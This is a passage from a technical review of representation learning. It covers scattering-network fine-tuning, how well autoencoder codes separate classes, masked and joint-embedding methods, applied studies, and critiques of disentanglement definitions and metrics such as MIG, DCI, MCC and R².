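One reason to stay close is interpretability, since a network that moves far from its starting weights may no longer compute anything like scattering. The other is statistical. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network within a distance R of the starting weights satisfies

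true error ≤ margin error + 4 √[ (R² h ln(4dh)/τ² + ln(6M/δ)) / (M − 1) ]

The margin error is the share of the M training images that the network gets wrong or gets right by no more than a chosen margin. The network has d weight matrices, and h is the largest number of rows or columns in any of them. The tolerance τ is the size of weight changes the network can absorb without its outputs moving by more than a quarter of the margin. When the term with R dominates, halving the distance helps about as much as quadrupling the number of training images.

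The proof compares two bell-shaped distributions of weights, one centered on the starting weights and one on the trained weights. The farther apart the two distributions are, the more the training data could have shaped the network, and the weaker the guarantee. The proof works only because the starting weights do not depend on the training data.

The bound is loose. The largest training set from DTD, one of the texture collections in the experiments, has about 3,000 images. With that many images and δ = 5%, the square-root term adds 26 percentage points even if the weights do not move. For a network with ten weight matrices no larger than 100 × 100, the bound exceeds 100% unless R is less than about half of τ. Zhang and colleagues do not calculate the bound for their networks and present it as a guide to design.

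### Results on four image collections

The experiments used four data sets:

- **DTD** has 5,640 images in 47 classes named after visual qualities, such as "striped" and "dotted".
- **EuroSAT** has satellite images sorted by land use.
- **MinC-2500** has photographs of materials in everyday scenes and is the least texture-like of the four.
- **SuroTex** has images of surfaces and is the closest to classical textures.

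Zhang and colleagues compared the fine-tuned network with three alternatives: the same network trained from random weights, the fixed scattering transform with a trained classifier, and ScatNet B.A., which keeps its wavelets fixed but learns how to combine their outputs between blocks. None of the networks was pretrained on other images. The table gives test accuracy and the within-class variance ratio after training on all available training images, with λ = 0 for the fine-tuned network.

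| Network | DTD | EuroSAT | MinC-2500 | SuroTex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned scattering | 43.25%, 2.50 | 94.45%, 0.38 | 57.19%, 2.32 | 98.87%, 0.15 |
| Random start | 34.10%, 2.33 | 91.98%, 0.33 | 55.36%, 2.09 | 98.77%, 0.26 |
| Fixed scattering | 35.42%, 3.16 | 87.10%, 0.42 | 40.57%, 3.98 | 94.60%, 0.12 |
| ScatNet B.A. | 21.93%, 2.37 | 91.95%, 0.27 | 69.61%, 1.35 | 99.47%, 0.14 |

The preset weights helped most when data were scarce. With about six training images per class on DTD, the fine-tuned network reached 19.3%, compared with 17.2% for fixed scattering, 11.1% for the random start and 6.9% for ScatNet B.A. With a single image per class on SuroTex, it reached 60.1%, compared with 49.0% for the random start. On MinC-2500, ScatNet B.A. did better once it had 1% of the training images and finished 12 points higher, so with plenty of data the preset weights did not make up for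 a less suitable design.

Smaller movements generally went with smaller gaps between training and test accuracy, which is consistent with the bound. On MinC-2500, raising λ from 0 to 1 cut the gap from 20 points to 3, but it also lowered test accuracy from 57.2% to 50.0%. With full training data, the version without a penalty was the most accurate fine-tuned network on all four data sets.

### Why the tightest classes were not the most accurate

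On three of the four data sets, the network with the lowest variance ratio was not the most accurate. The mismatch was largest on SuroTex, where fixed scattering had the lowest ratio and the worst accuracy. On DTD, the network with a random start had a slightly lower ratio than the fine-tuned network but was 9 points less accurate.

Zhang and colleagues state that all their reported numbers come from the held-out test set, although their description of the ratio does not repeat this. The random-start network's ratio fell from 6.42 to 2.33 as the DTD training set grew tenfold. That fits a test set, because Hui and colleagues found that test codes become more compact with more training images, whereas training codes become less compact. If the ratios came from training images instead, memorization would be an easy explanation, since the random-start network classified 99% of its DTD training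 images correctly, compared with 91% for the fine-tuned network and 49% for fixed scattering.

Part of the answer is that the two networks were about equally compact on DTD. Their ratios of 2.33 and 2.50 have standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.09 across runs. ScatNet B.A. had a similar ratio, 2.37, but an accuracy of only 22%. In all of these networks, the codes vary more within classes than the class means do, so none is close to collapse. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation between the ratio and accuracy. Much of it comes from both improving with more training data, and the correlation is a poor guide to which of these networks is best.

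The ratio also averages over all classes, so a few distant classes can make it small even when others overlap. Suppose three classes lie along a line, each with a spread of 1. With means at −3, 0 and 3, the ratio is 0.17 and a classifier that picks the nearest mean is right 91% of the time. If the means move to 0, 1 and 20, the ratio falls to 0.01, but accuracy drops to 79% because the first two classes overlap more.

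The classifier may also be a cause, because it learned its boundaries from training images, while the ratio uses the class means of the test images. If the codes of new images are tightly clustered by class but shifted from the training codes, the ratio stays low while the old boundaries misclassify them. A linear probe trained on codes of new images could show how much accuracy this shift loses, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one.

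They also project the codes onto the directions that the linear classifier uses before computing the ratio. For the 47 classes of DTD, there are at most 46 such directions. The projection sensibly removes variation that cannot affect the classifier's answer, but it makes ratios harder to compare between networks, because each network has its own classifier and so its own projection. Stretching the codes within the projected space can also still change the ratio without changing which classes are separable.

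A broader explanation is that pushing classes apart can itself encourage overfitting. Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation* that good generalization depends on features that leave classes somewhat entangled, which agrees with the benefit Frosst and colleagues found from mixing classes. The DTD results do not isolate this effect. When Zhang and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 1, the fine-tuned network's ratio fell from 2.50 to 2.32 and its accuracy from 43.3% to 40.8%. Its training accuracy also fell, from 91% to 83%, so the network overfit less as its classes became tighter. The penalty probably lowered accuracy by limiting what the network could learn.

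### Whether the filters are still wavelets

Zhang and colleagues ran three tests of whether fine-tuning preserved the meaning of the starting weights:

- **Zero sum.** The values of a wavelet must sum to zero. The typical fine-tuned filter stayed much closer to this than the typical filter of the random-start network. The worst fine-tuned filters drifted further as the training set grew, though the penalty limited the drift. Passing this test does not prove that a filter is a wavelet, since many other patterns also sum to zero.
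- **Distance to the nearest wavelet.** The starting filters are Morlet wavelets, which are waves that fade out away from the center. For each trained filter, Zhang and colleagues found the best-fitting Morlet wavelet and measured the remaining difference. Filters that had moved less fitted better. Fine-tuned filters also fitted better than random-start filters that had moved equally far, but this is a weak comparison because the random filters did not start out as wavelets.
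- **Changes to the whole set.** Scattering needs wavelets of various sizes and orientations, so the third test tracked changes in each filter's orientation, frequency and width. With λ = 1, these were close to zero on all four data sets. With λ = 0, they were much larger on every data set except EuroSAT.

The network that is easiest to interpret is therefore not the most accurate. With full training data, choosing λ = 1 over λ = 0 lowers accuracy by 1 to 7 points. None of the three tests isolates how much the trained network combines channels, so a network could pass all three and still compute something other than scattering.

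Zhang and colleagues call the result "specific algorithmic interpretability", because the explanation applies to particular weights and not just to the network's design. If the filters stay close to wavelets, a researcher can describe how the network computes a coordinate: it measures fine ripples at one angle, measures how their strength varies at a coarser scale, and averages the result over the image. This description does not give the coordinate a name such as "striped" or "woven", because a striped texture changes many coordinates at once and one coordinate may respond to several kinds of texture. The linear classifier combines all the coordinates, so even a person who knows every operation has no short explanation of why the network called an image woven. Zhang and colleagues tested the filters mathematically and did not test whether people could use them to predict the network's answers.

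## Autoencoders trained only to reconstruct

The trained networks in the previous section learned from class labels, so the labels could explain why their classes moved apart. An ordinary autoencoder is trained without labels. Its only objective is to produce codes from which the decoder can reconstruct the input, so any separation of classes is a side effect.

Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov gave the best-known demonstration of this side effect in their 2006 paper *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks*. They compressed images of handwritten digits into two coordinates and plotted the results, with a different color or symbol for each digit. Many of the digits formed visible groups, whereas they overlapped heavily in a plot of the first two principal components. News stories, represented as word frequencies, also grouped by topic more clearly than under a comparable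 linear method.

Digits on an empty background are an easy case, however. In photographs, much of what an autoencoder must reconstruct is unrelated to the class.

### Pixel variance and class

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, argue that squared reconstruction error rewards an encoder for keeping whatever varies most in the pixels, whether or not that variation distinguishes the classes. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) similarly argues that the code leaves out features that have little effect on reconstruction.

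Balestriero and LeCun start with a linear model in which a decoder Z and a classifier W share one encoder V:

loss = ‖WᵀVᵀX − Y‖² + λ‖ZᵀVᵀX − X‖²

X contains the images, Y contains their labels, and λ sets the weight of reconstruction. With λ = 0, the model is an ordinary least-squares classifier. As λ grows, the encoder approaches PCA, which keeps the directions of greatest variance.

Suppose an image has six pixels. One shows the background and is +3 or −3. The other five show an animal's ears and are all +1 if the ears are pointed and all −1 if they are floppy. Background and ears vary independently, and only the ears determine the class. The background has a variance of 9, and the component that combines the five ear pixels has a variance of 5. A linear autoencoder with a single coordinate keeps the background, because losing the ears adds 5 to the reconstruction error, whereas losing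 the background would add 9. Its code therefore contains no information about the class. If the loss also included the error in predicting the class labels, coded as +1 and −1, the encoder would keep the ears as long as λ, the weight on reconstruction error relative to label error, was below ¼.

To measure this conflict in real data, Balestriero and LeCun calculate how much of the class structure lies in the first k principal components:

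alignment(k) = ‖YᵀY Pₖ‖² / ‖YᵀY P‖²

The matrix YᵀY records which images share a class. Each column of P gives the values of one principal component across all the images, rescaled to a common size, and Pₖ contains the first k columns. The score ranges from 0, when those k components are useless to a linear classifier, to 1, when the remaining components would add nothing. In the six-pixel example, alignment(1) is 0 and alignment(2) is 1.

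Balestriero and LeCun computed the score for seven image collections. For images without a background, the score was already high when the code was a fifth as wide as the input. It was lower for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs but a tenth as many classes. For Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and more varied photographs, the score rose only in proportion to the code's width, so a linear autoencoder would need a code as wide as the image to keep all the class information.

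Real autoencoders are nonlinear, but Balestriero and LeCun prove that the linear analysis also describes a sufficiently flexible nonlinear encoder at the start of training, and throughout training if the decoder is linear.

### Where the class information lies

Balestriero and LeCun also removed components from the images and trained a small ResNet with labels to classify what was left. On Tiny ImageNet, the ResNet reached 45% test accuracy using the largest components, which held 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% using the smallest, which held 20%. The two sets overlap, since their shares add up to 110%, but the result shows that an image can lose most of its variance and remain recognizable to a network.

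*Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this, because it found that the components with the most variance are usually the most useful for classification. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two studies divided the images. Balestriero and LeCun chose components by their share of the variance, and it takes many small components to make up even a small share. On CIFAR-10, Ramesh and colleagues report that five components hold 90% of the variance and the other 3,067 hold the rest. When they compared bands with equal numbers of components, accuracy fell from the band with the most variance to the band with the least, where it was 20% (chance is 10%).

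Both studies found class information in components that contribute little to reconstruction. In one test, Ramesh and colleagues filtered ImageNet photographs until only a band of fine detail remained. People could not recognize the images, but a network trained on them reached 65% accuracy. The large components, which matter most for reconstruction, are individually informative, but a narrow code discards thousands of small ones that are informative together. The title of Balestriero and LeCun's paper is therefore too strong in calling the features that matter for reconstruction "uninformative".

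These experiments show where the class information is in the images. They do not measure how well an autoencoder's code separates the classes, because every classifier learned directly from labeled images.

### Slow learning and equal reconstructions

A wider code can represent the small components, but the network learns them last. When gradient descent trains a single linear layer, each step removes a share of each component's error that is proportional to that component's variance. In the six-pixel example, a learning rate that removes 90% of the background error per step removes only 50% of the ear error. After three steps, 0.1% of the background error is left, compared with 12.5% of the ear error.

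The gap is much larger in photographs, where the variances fall off steeply. Balestriero and LeCun observed the same order of learning in convolutional and fully connected autoencoders. Reconstructions can therefore look good long before the code stops becoming more useful for classification.

A low reconstruction error also does not determine how the code arranges the classes. The raw pixels of the two-pixel images and the code (a, b) both allow exact reconstruction, but only the code makes left and right linearly separable. Balestriero and LeCun found a similar difference on a set of ten ImageNet classes. They trained pairs of ResNet-34 autoencoders that reached the same reconstruction error on both training and test images, but classifiers trained on the codes had accuracies ranging from 50% to almost 90%.

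The experiment shows that separating the classes need not make reconstruction worse, and that the reconstruction error does not indicate whether an encoder has separated them. It does not show that two autoencoders trained only to reconstruct can differ this much, because the more accurate autoencoder in each pair was also trained with labels to classify the images.

### Why masking can help and Gaussian noise does not

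A denoising autoencoder receives a damaged input and has to rebuild the original. The kind of damage affects which components are worth keeping.

Adding Gaussian noise with the same variance σ² in every direction does not change the ranking of the components. In the linear model, a component with variance v contributes v²/(v + σ²) to the variance that the autoencoder reconstructs. This contribution grows with v at any noise level, so the encoder keeps the same components as it would without noise. In the six-pixel example, it still keeps the background. Balestriero and LeCun prove that this kind of noise cannot change the performance of a linear classifier on the code, whatever the task.

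Masking sets random parts of the input to zero, which favors components that can be predicted from the remaining parts. Suppose training hides each of the six pixels with a probability of 75%. The background pixel cannot be predicted from the others, so the autoencoder can rebuild only a quarter of the background variance, or 2.25. The ears appear in five pixels, at least one of which usually stays visible, and the best linear encoder can rebuild 3.125 of the ear variance. So an encoder with one coordinate now keeps the ears, and the classes become separable.

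The same mechanism can do harm when the background fills many pixels and the class depends on one small detail, because masking would then favor the background even more. In Balestriero and LeCun's calculations, masking improved alignment for CIFAR-100, especially with narrow codes. For a dataset of Arabic digits, where alignment was already high, masking lowered it unless the masks were single pixels. The best mask size varied between datasets, so choosing one well requires some knowledge of the task.

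Masked autoencoders (MAEs) apply this idea to large image networks. Balestriero and LeCun report that masking raised an MAE's accuracy on ImageNet from about 50% to 74%. They also note that MAEs keep improving after 1,600 passes through the data, and that training the encoder further with labels raises accuracy from about 70% to 84%. Masking therefore reduces the mismatch between reconstruction and classification but does not remove it.

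### Predicting codes instead of pixels

Joint-embedding methods avoid reconstruction. They make two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colors, and train the encoder to give both versions similar codes. A further constraint prevents the encoder from giving every image the same code. Since no decoder has to reproduce the pixels, training does not reward the encoder for storing background details that would only help reconstruction.

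*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches using linear encoders. In its model, the data have important and irrelevant components, and the alterations consist of added noise. A classifier trained with labels learns to ignore the irrelevant components if it sees enough examples. Without labels, the alterations must also disturb the irrelevant components strongly enough, however much data there is. The required strength depends on the method.

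The six-pixel images show how large the difference can be. Suppose training adds noise only to the background pixel. According to Van Assel and colleagues' formulas, a reconstruction-based encoder with one coordinate switches from the background to the ears when the variance of the noise exceeds 7.2. A joint-embedding encoder switches with any amount of noise, because the ears are then the only component that is identical in both versions. If training also adds noise with a variance of 1 to all six pixels, the extra background noise needs a variance above 9.4 for the reconstruction-based encoder to switch and above 0.8 for the joint-embedding encoder.

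Reconstruction has the advantage when the irrelevant components are weak. It then ranks the important components first anyway and depends less on well-chosen alterations.

Van Assel and colleagues tested the prediction with linear probes on 100 ImageNet classes, using images damaged by pixelation, noise or zoom blur. The table shows the results averaged over the three kinds of damage.

| Method | Training target | Accuracy, mildest damage | Accuracy, most severe damage | Relative drop |
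|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | Pixels | 63.5% | 47.6% | 25.1% |
| DINO | Codes | 68.6% | 61.4% | 10.5% |
| BYOL | Codes | 68.0% | 59.6% | 12.4% |

Comparing MAE with DINO is more informative than comparing it with BYOL, because MAE and DINO both used vision transformers while BYOL used a ResNet. The three methods also differ in other training details, so the choice between pixels and codes may not explain the whole gap.

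### Delayed buses

Reconstruction did better in an applied study of bus trips. In *Detecting bus delays and service anomalies in Niterói*, Germano and Campelo (2026) trained an autoencoder on 22,605 trips in a Brazilian city. The input was a minute-by-minute record of up to 64 minutes with 12 measurements, such as speed, progress along the route and rainfall, and the code had 64 coordinates. They then trained classifiers to recognize the 21% of trips that ran at least five minutes late, using timetables that the autoencoder was not given.

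They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen late trip a higher score than a randomly chosen punctual one. Random guessing gives 0.5. All results below are from days not used to train either the encoder or the classifier.

| Input to the classifier | Linear classifier | Boosted decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder code | 0.811 | 0.838 |
| Joint-embedding code (SimCLR) | 0.807 | 0.819 |
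| Simple statistics of each measurement | 0.803 | 0.846 |

The autoencoder's code made late trips slightly easier to separate with a linear boundary than simple statistics did. The advantage was clearer on a second measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, which rose from 0.531 to 0.564. But decision trees, which can draw nonlinear boundaries, did at least as well with the simple statistics as with the code. The encoder had made the information easier for a linear classifier to use, but it had not made the best classifier more accurate.

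The autoencoder also did somewhat better than SimCLR, a joint-embedding method. This may be because progress along the route, by far the most useful measurement for detecting delays, is also something an autoencoder has to store to rebuild a trip. If so, the important features are strong in this case, but Germano and Campelo did not test this explanation.

### What one coordinate can tell

Germano and Campelo also tested each of the 64 coordinates separately. The best one reached a ROC-AUC of 0.606, while all 64 together reached 0.771 in the same analysis. (The table's higher figure of 0.811 comes from their main comparison.) Information about delays was therefore spread over many coordinates. Their conclusion that no coordinate is individually interpretable goes further than their test, because they compared the coordinates only with the delay label. A coordinate could still track speed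 or rainfall.

Reconstruction error alone cannot favor a code with one property per coordinate over a mixed one, because the decoder can undo any invertible mixing of the coordinates. For example, Van Assel and colleagues' solution for linear autoencoders remains optimal after any such mixing. Variational autoencoders add a penalty that restricts such mixing.

*Image Difference Quantification Using Autoencoder-Based Latent Representations* (Sharma, Yim and Forlines, 2026) reports a much cleaner separation between 1,000 dog and 1,000 cat photographs. Along a single axis, the codes of the two classes barely overlapped. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for codes that point in the same direction, was 0.79 between dogs, 0.77 between cats and 0.32 between a dog and a cat.

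This does not conflict with the bus study. The axis was the first principal component of the codes, which is a weighted sum of all 128 or 256 coordinates, so the result does not show that any single coordinate distinguishes dogs from cats.

The separation itself also needs confirmation. Sharma and colleagues do not report a classifier's accuracy on the codes or a test on images kept out of training. If the dog and cat photographs came from different sources, a difference in lighting or background could have separated them. In the paper's table for other images, the reported share of pairs above a similarity threshold rises as the threshold rises, which is impossible.

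A single coordinate of an autoencoder's code for brain scans can carry nearly as much class information as the whole code. In *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, Gorriz (2026) trained an autoencoder with eight coordinates on scans of 282 people, half of them with Alzheimer's disease, without using the diagnoses. On 94 other people, classifiers that used one coordinate each had error rates between 28% and 36%, compared with 29% for a classifier that used all eight.

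The coordinates thus seem to share much of the same information about the disease, such as a general loss of brain tissue. In factor disentangling, each coordinate would instead track a separate property. Gorriz warns against identifying a coordinate with the hippocampus or any other structure, because the encoder computes each coordinate from the whole brain.

### Matching codes to brain regions

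An earlier study shows how easily such anatomical labels can arise. In *Latent space projections and atlases*, Gorriz, Segovia and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on 818 scans of the brain's gray matter. They reduced the codes to three dimensions with several methods and compared each dimension with the amount of gray matter in 116 regions.

Raw correlations made many regions look important. With 300 scans, a correlation of 0.11 is statistically significant, although it explains only about 1.2% of the variance. Many of these associations disappeared when Gorriz and colleagues tested for significance and then applied a stricter correction.

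They also counted the regions that, combined with one dimension of the code, could distinguish healthy people from patients. A region counted only if a cautious upper limit on the classification error was below 50%. The results depended heavily on the method used to reduce the codes.

| Method | Regions for Alzheimer's disease | Regions for mild cognitive impairment |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 116 for the first two dimensions, 0–3 for the third | 0 |
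| t-SNE | About 53–74 | 1–11 |
| UMAP | Often 70 or more | At most 3 |
| Partial least squares | 116 | 116 |

Partial least squares uses the diagnoses to choose its dimensions, and Gorriz and colleagues attribute its perfect scores to overfitting. The other three methods, which do not use the diagnoses, found few or no regions for mild impairment. Even the strong PCA result for Alzheimer's disease does not justify naming a dimension after a region, because the same dimension passed the test with all 116 regions.

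### Clusters that are not in the data

Separate groups in a code can also be misleading, because an encoder can stretch some parts of the input space and squeeze others. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1. The encoder z = tanh(10x) maps 85% of them to within 0.1 of −1 or 1. A plot of the codes would show two dense clusters with few points between them. The decoder can still recover every input exactly, so perfect reconstruction does not rule out this distortion.

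In *Parameter compression in the flux landscape*, Chauhan, Cicoli and colleagues (2026) compressed possible solutions of string theory, each described by 12 whole numbers, into codes with two coordinates. The codes formed distinct clusters, and solutions with small values of a quantity called the superpotential gathered near the center. Chauhan and colleagues caution that clusters in the code need not correspond to clusters among the original solutions. They also trained the encoder to make the superpotential predictable from the code, so the grouping by that quantity does not show what training for reconstruction alone would produce.

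A t-SNE plot adds further distortion, making the gaps between groups and their apparent sizes unreliable. Some groups come from the way researchers prepared the data. In the bus study, Germano and Campelo trained five autoencoders on different subsets of the days and plotted all their codes together using t-SNE. The plot showed five clear lobes, which corresponded to the five encoders rather than to five kinds of trip. Separately trained encoders can arrange the same information differently, so their codes do not belong on the same plot.

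A similar problem affected their search for unusual trips. They treated a high reconstruction error as a sign of disrupted service, and the results pointed to a citywide disruption on March 23, a day of heavy rain. The apparent disruption disappeared when they removed rainfall from the input and retrained the autoencoder, because the high error had come from the network's poor reconstruction of rare rainfall values.

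## Scores for one factor per coordinate, and how they fail

In the bus and brain-scan studies, researchers compared single coordinates with one label or a list of brain regions. To test whether a code disentangles factors, they would need the true value of every factor for every input, a definition of what counts as separate, and a score that measures separation under that definition. Researchers disagree about the definition, and a 2026 test on artificial codes found serious errors in all the common scores.

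### Three definitions

The oldest definition pairs factors with coordinates, and researchers interpret it in two ways. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* cites some papers in which a change in one coordinate must change only one factor, and others in which a change in one factor must change only one coordinate. The two-pixel images, whose factors are position a and brightness b, show that these requirements differ. The code (a, a, b) meets the first but not the second, because moving the spot changes two coordinates. The single-coordinate code 2a + b meets the second but not the first, because its coordinate mixes both factors, even though it has a different value for each of the four images.

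In 2018, two pairs of researchers independently split the definition into three properties. Eastwood and Williams, in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, called them disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. A code has disentanglement if each coordinate captures at most one factor, completeness if each factor is captured by a single coordinate, and informativeness if the code as a whole keeps the information about the factors. Ridgeway and Mozer called the same properties modularity, compactness and explicitness.

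Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, start from changes in the world instead of a list of factors. Their example is an object on a grid that can move horizontally, move vertically or change color. The grid wraps around at its edges, and the colors form a circle of hues. Each kind of change leaves the other two properties alone. If w is a state of this world, g is one of the changes and f(w) is the code of the resulting image, the definition requires

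f(g·w) = g·f(w),

so every change in the world corresponds to a fixed operation on the code. The latent space must also split into separate parts, each of which responds to only one kind of change.

A part of the representation can have several coordinates. Two suit hue because they can trace a full circle, whereas a single coordinate has to jump somewhere between the last hue and the first. In a demonstration by Higgins and colleagues, a network trained without labels used roughly one coordinate for each of the three properties, but did not preserve the circular structure of hue.

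The parts also don't need to line up with the coordinates. In the mixed code (a + b, a − b), changing the position always moves the code along one diagonal, and changing the brightness always moves it along the other. The mixed code therefore meets this definition, as does any other invertible linear mixture of a and b. The raw pixels don't meet it, because changing the brightness sometimes moves the image along the left pixel's axis and sometimes along the right pixel's axis. A code may therefore meet Higgins and colleagues' definition without having any coordinate that a person could name.

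However, the definition from Higgins and colleagues rules out some separations that seem natural. Rotating an object by 90° around one axis and then around another gives a different result from the same rotations in reverse order. Because the order matters, rotations around the three axes have to share one part of the code, even though a list of factors might include three separate angles. The definition also leaves open which changes to treat as separate, since Higgins and colleagues assume that someone has already found a useful split. A researcher could treat all movement as one kind of change or split it into horizontal and vertical movement, and a code may be disentangled under the first choice but not the second.

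The third definition comes from statistics. It assumes that unknown factors z generated each input, and asks how closely the code c recovers them. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, distinguish three levels:

- Each coordinate equals one factor, up to its sign and the order of the coordinates. Other papers also allow rescaling, but Eastwood and colleagues assume that all factors and coordinates already have the same variance.
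- Each coordinate is an invertible function of one factor, such as its cube.
- The code is an invertible linear mixture of the factors.

The factors are identifiable at one of these levels if every model that perfectly fits the data recovers them at least that well. Without further assumptions, they usually are not. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1999 result that independent factors cannot be recovered if the process that turns them into data may be any nonlinear function. For example, suppose two independent factors have the same normal distribution. If an encoder rotates them by 45°, the two resulting mixtures are also independent and have the same distribution. A decoder can undo the rotation, so the mixtures fit the data as well as the original factors do.

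Lachapelle and colleagues get around this by using additional information. Their example is a video of a tree, a robot and a ball, plus a record of an agent's actions. If each action directly affects only some of the objects, or each object's position depends on only a few earlier positions, they can train the encoder to find the code with the fewest such influences. They prove that this code recovers the factors, though some may stay mixed, and that the pattern of influences determines which. The proof assumes that the factors do not affect one another within a time step.

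### When factors are correlated

Most banana-shaped fruits are yellow, so a coordinate that records shape perfectly also carries information about color. *Rethinking Disentanglement* uses this example to show that the first definition fails for correlated factors, at least if "captures one factor" means "carries information about only one factor". Under that reading, no coordinate could capture shape completely and still count as disentangled. The paper proposes a conditional version, in which the coordinate adds no information about color or anything else in the image, such as the background, once the shape is known. The coordinate should also contain all of the image's information about shape.

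The other two definitions avoid this problem because they concern how the code responds to the factors, not how often particular combinations occur. Painting a banana red should change only the part of the code for color, however rare red bananas are. But Higgins and colleagues' definition requires every combination to be possible, because otherwise a change could lead to a state that does not exist.

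Many training methods try to make the coordinates statistically independent, which is the wrong target for correlated factors. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that no encoder can store correlated factors in independent parts of the code, even if training supplies the value of every factor. It recommends conditional independence instead. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) reports that existing methods failed to separate correlated factors in an experiment with 4,260 models. A few labels were enough to realign the mixed coordinates afterward.

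Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, calculate what independence costs. They assume that someone has measured the factors and can apply any invertible linear map to the code. Suppose two factors have a correlation of 0.8 and the code contains both exactly. Their formulas then give the highest correlation that each coordinate can have with its own factor:

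| Additional requirement | Correlation with own factor |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| The two coordinates are uncorrelated | 0.89 |
| Each coordinate is uncorrelated with the other factor | 0.60 |

The last requirement is the most harmful, although it sounds most like "one factor per coordinate". To remove every trace of color from the shape coordinate, the encoder also has to remove the part of shape that goes along with color. Łazęcka and Szczurek prove that the three cases have the same order for any number of factors, with ties when the factors do not conflict.

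### Four scores

All four common scores require the true factor values, so researchers compute them mostly on artificial data, such as rendered images, where a program has set factors such as each object's size and position.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, introduced the mutual information gap (MIG). Mutual information I measures how many bits one quantity reveals about another, and the entropy H is the number of bits needed to specify a factor completely. For each of the K factors, the score compares the coordinate that reveals the most about it with the runner-up:

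MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [ I(best coordinate; zₖ) − I(runner-up; zₖ) ] / H(zₖ)

In the code (a, b), a contains the full bit of information about position and b contains none, so the gap is 1. In the mixed code (a + b, a − b), each coordinate contains half a bit. A value of 2 or −2 determines the position, but half the images have the value 0, which is compatible with either position. Both coordinates are equally informative, so the gap is 0. Chen and colleagues subtract the information in the second most informative coordinate to penalize both mixing and duplication, because they consider a second coordinate for the same factor unnecessary.

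DCI, named after Eastwood and Williams' three properties, uses a probe that predicts the factors from the code:

1. Train the probe and record how important each coordinate is for predicting each factor. Rescale these importances so that they add up to 1 for every factor.
2. For each coordinate, divide its importances by their sum. This gives shares p₁, …, p_K over the K factors.
3. Calculate the coordinate's disentanglement, 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ and the logarithm has base K.
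4. Average over the coordinates, giving more weight to those with more total importance.

Suppose a coordinate has importances of 0.9 and 0.1 for two factors. Its entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47, so its disentanglement is 0.53, which may seem low when nine-tenths of its importance is for one factor. The score would be 0 if the importances were equal and 1 if one of them were zero. It also depends on the number of factors. If there were eight more factors for which the coordinate had no importance, the base of the logarithm would be 10 and the score would be 0.86.

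Completeness applies the same calculation in the other direction, to each factor's shares over the coordinates. Informativeness is 1 minus the probe's prediction error. Readers can infer little about completeness or informativeness from a high disentanglement score alone, though papers often report only that score.

*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects to DCI's use of entropy. A coordinate that reflects one factor well and all others equally poorly ought to score high, but the paper constructs such a case in which DCI is only 0.6. The score also depends on the choice of probe. Eastwood and Williams used either random forests or Lasso, a linear probe that favors zero weights, while *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) used gradient-boosted trees, trained on 10,000 points and tested on 5,000.

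The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) needs no probe. Researchers calculate the absolute correlation between every coordinate and every factor, match coordinates with factors one to one to maximize the sum, and average the matched correlations. Some use rank correlation, which does not penalize a coordinate for being a curved but always increasing function of its factor.

R-squared (R²) is the share of a factor's variance that a probe can predict from the whole code, averaged over factors. It is close to DCI's informativeness and depends on how powerful the probe is. Eastwood and colleagues therefore add a score called explicitness, which is 1 if the weakest probe does as well as any stronger one. Explicitness tends to be higher for wider codes. On images with seven factors, widening an autoencoder's code from 10 to 500 coordinates raised explicitness from 0.72 to 0.93 but hardly changed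 informativeness.

Eastwood and colleagues also link the scores to the levels of recovery. If a code has as many coordinates as factors and a linear probe gives a perfect score on all three parts of DCI, each coordinate equals one factor up to sign and order. For a code with this many coordinates, a perfect R² from a linear probe alone guarantees only the third level, a linear mixture of the factors.

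The table shows the four scores for codes of the two-pixel images. DCI here refers only to its disentanglement part, and both DCI and R² use a linear probe.

| Code | What it does | MIG | DCI | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | Separates the factors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (a + b, a − b) | Mixes the factors in both coordinates | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |
| (a, a, b) | Stores position twice | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
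| (2a + b, noise) | Puts both factors in one coordinate | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| (a) | Drops brightness | 0.5 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Every score is correct for the first code, but each is also perfect for at least one code that mixes or omits a factor. The fourth code has a MIG of 1 because its single mixed coordinate contains all the information about both factors and no other coordinate is informative about either. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that MIG can become large in this way when training gathers several factors in one coordinate, and excludes such cases from its results. The two possible DCI values for the last code come from different versions of the score, explained below.

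### When noise scores high

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of this kind. They generated factor values and calculated codes from them with chosen formulas, without training an encoder. Since they knew exactly how each code related to the factors, any wrong verdict came from the score. They also surveyed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on recovering hidden factors and found that 25 used MCC, nine used R² and two used DCI.

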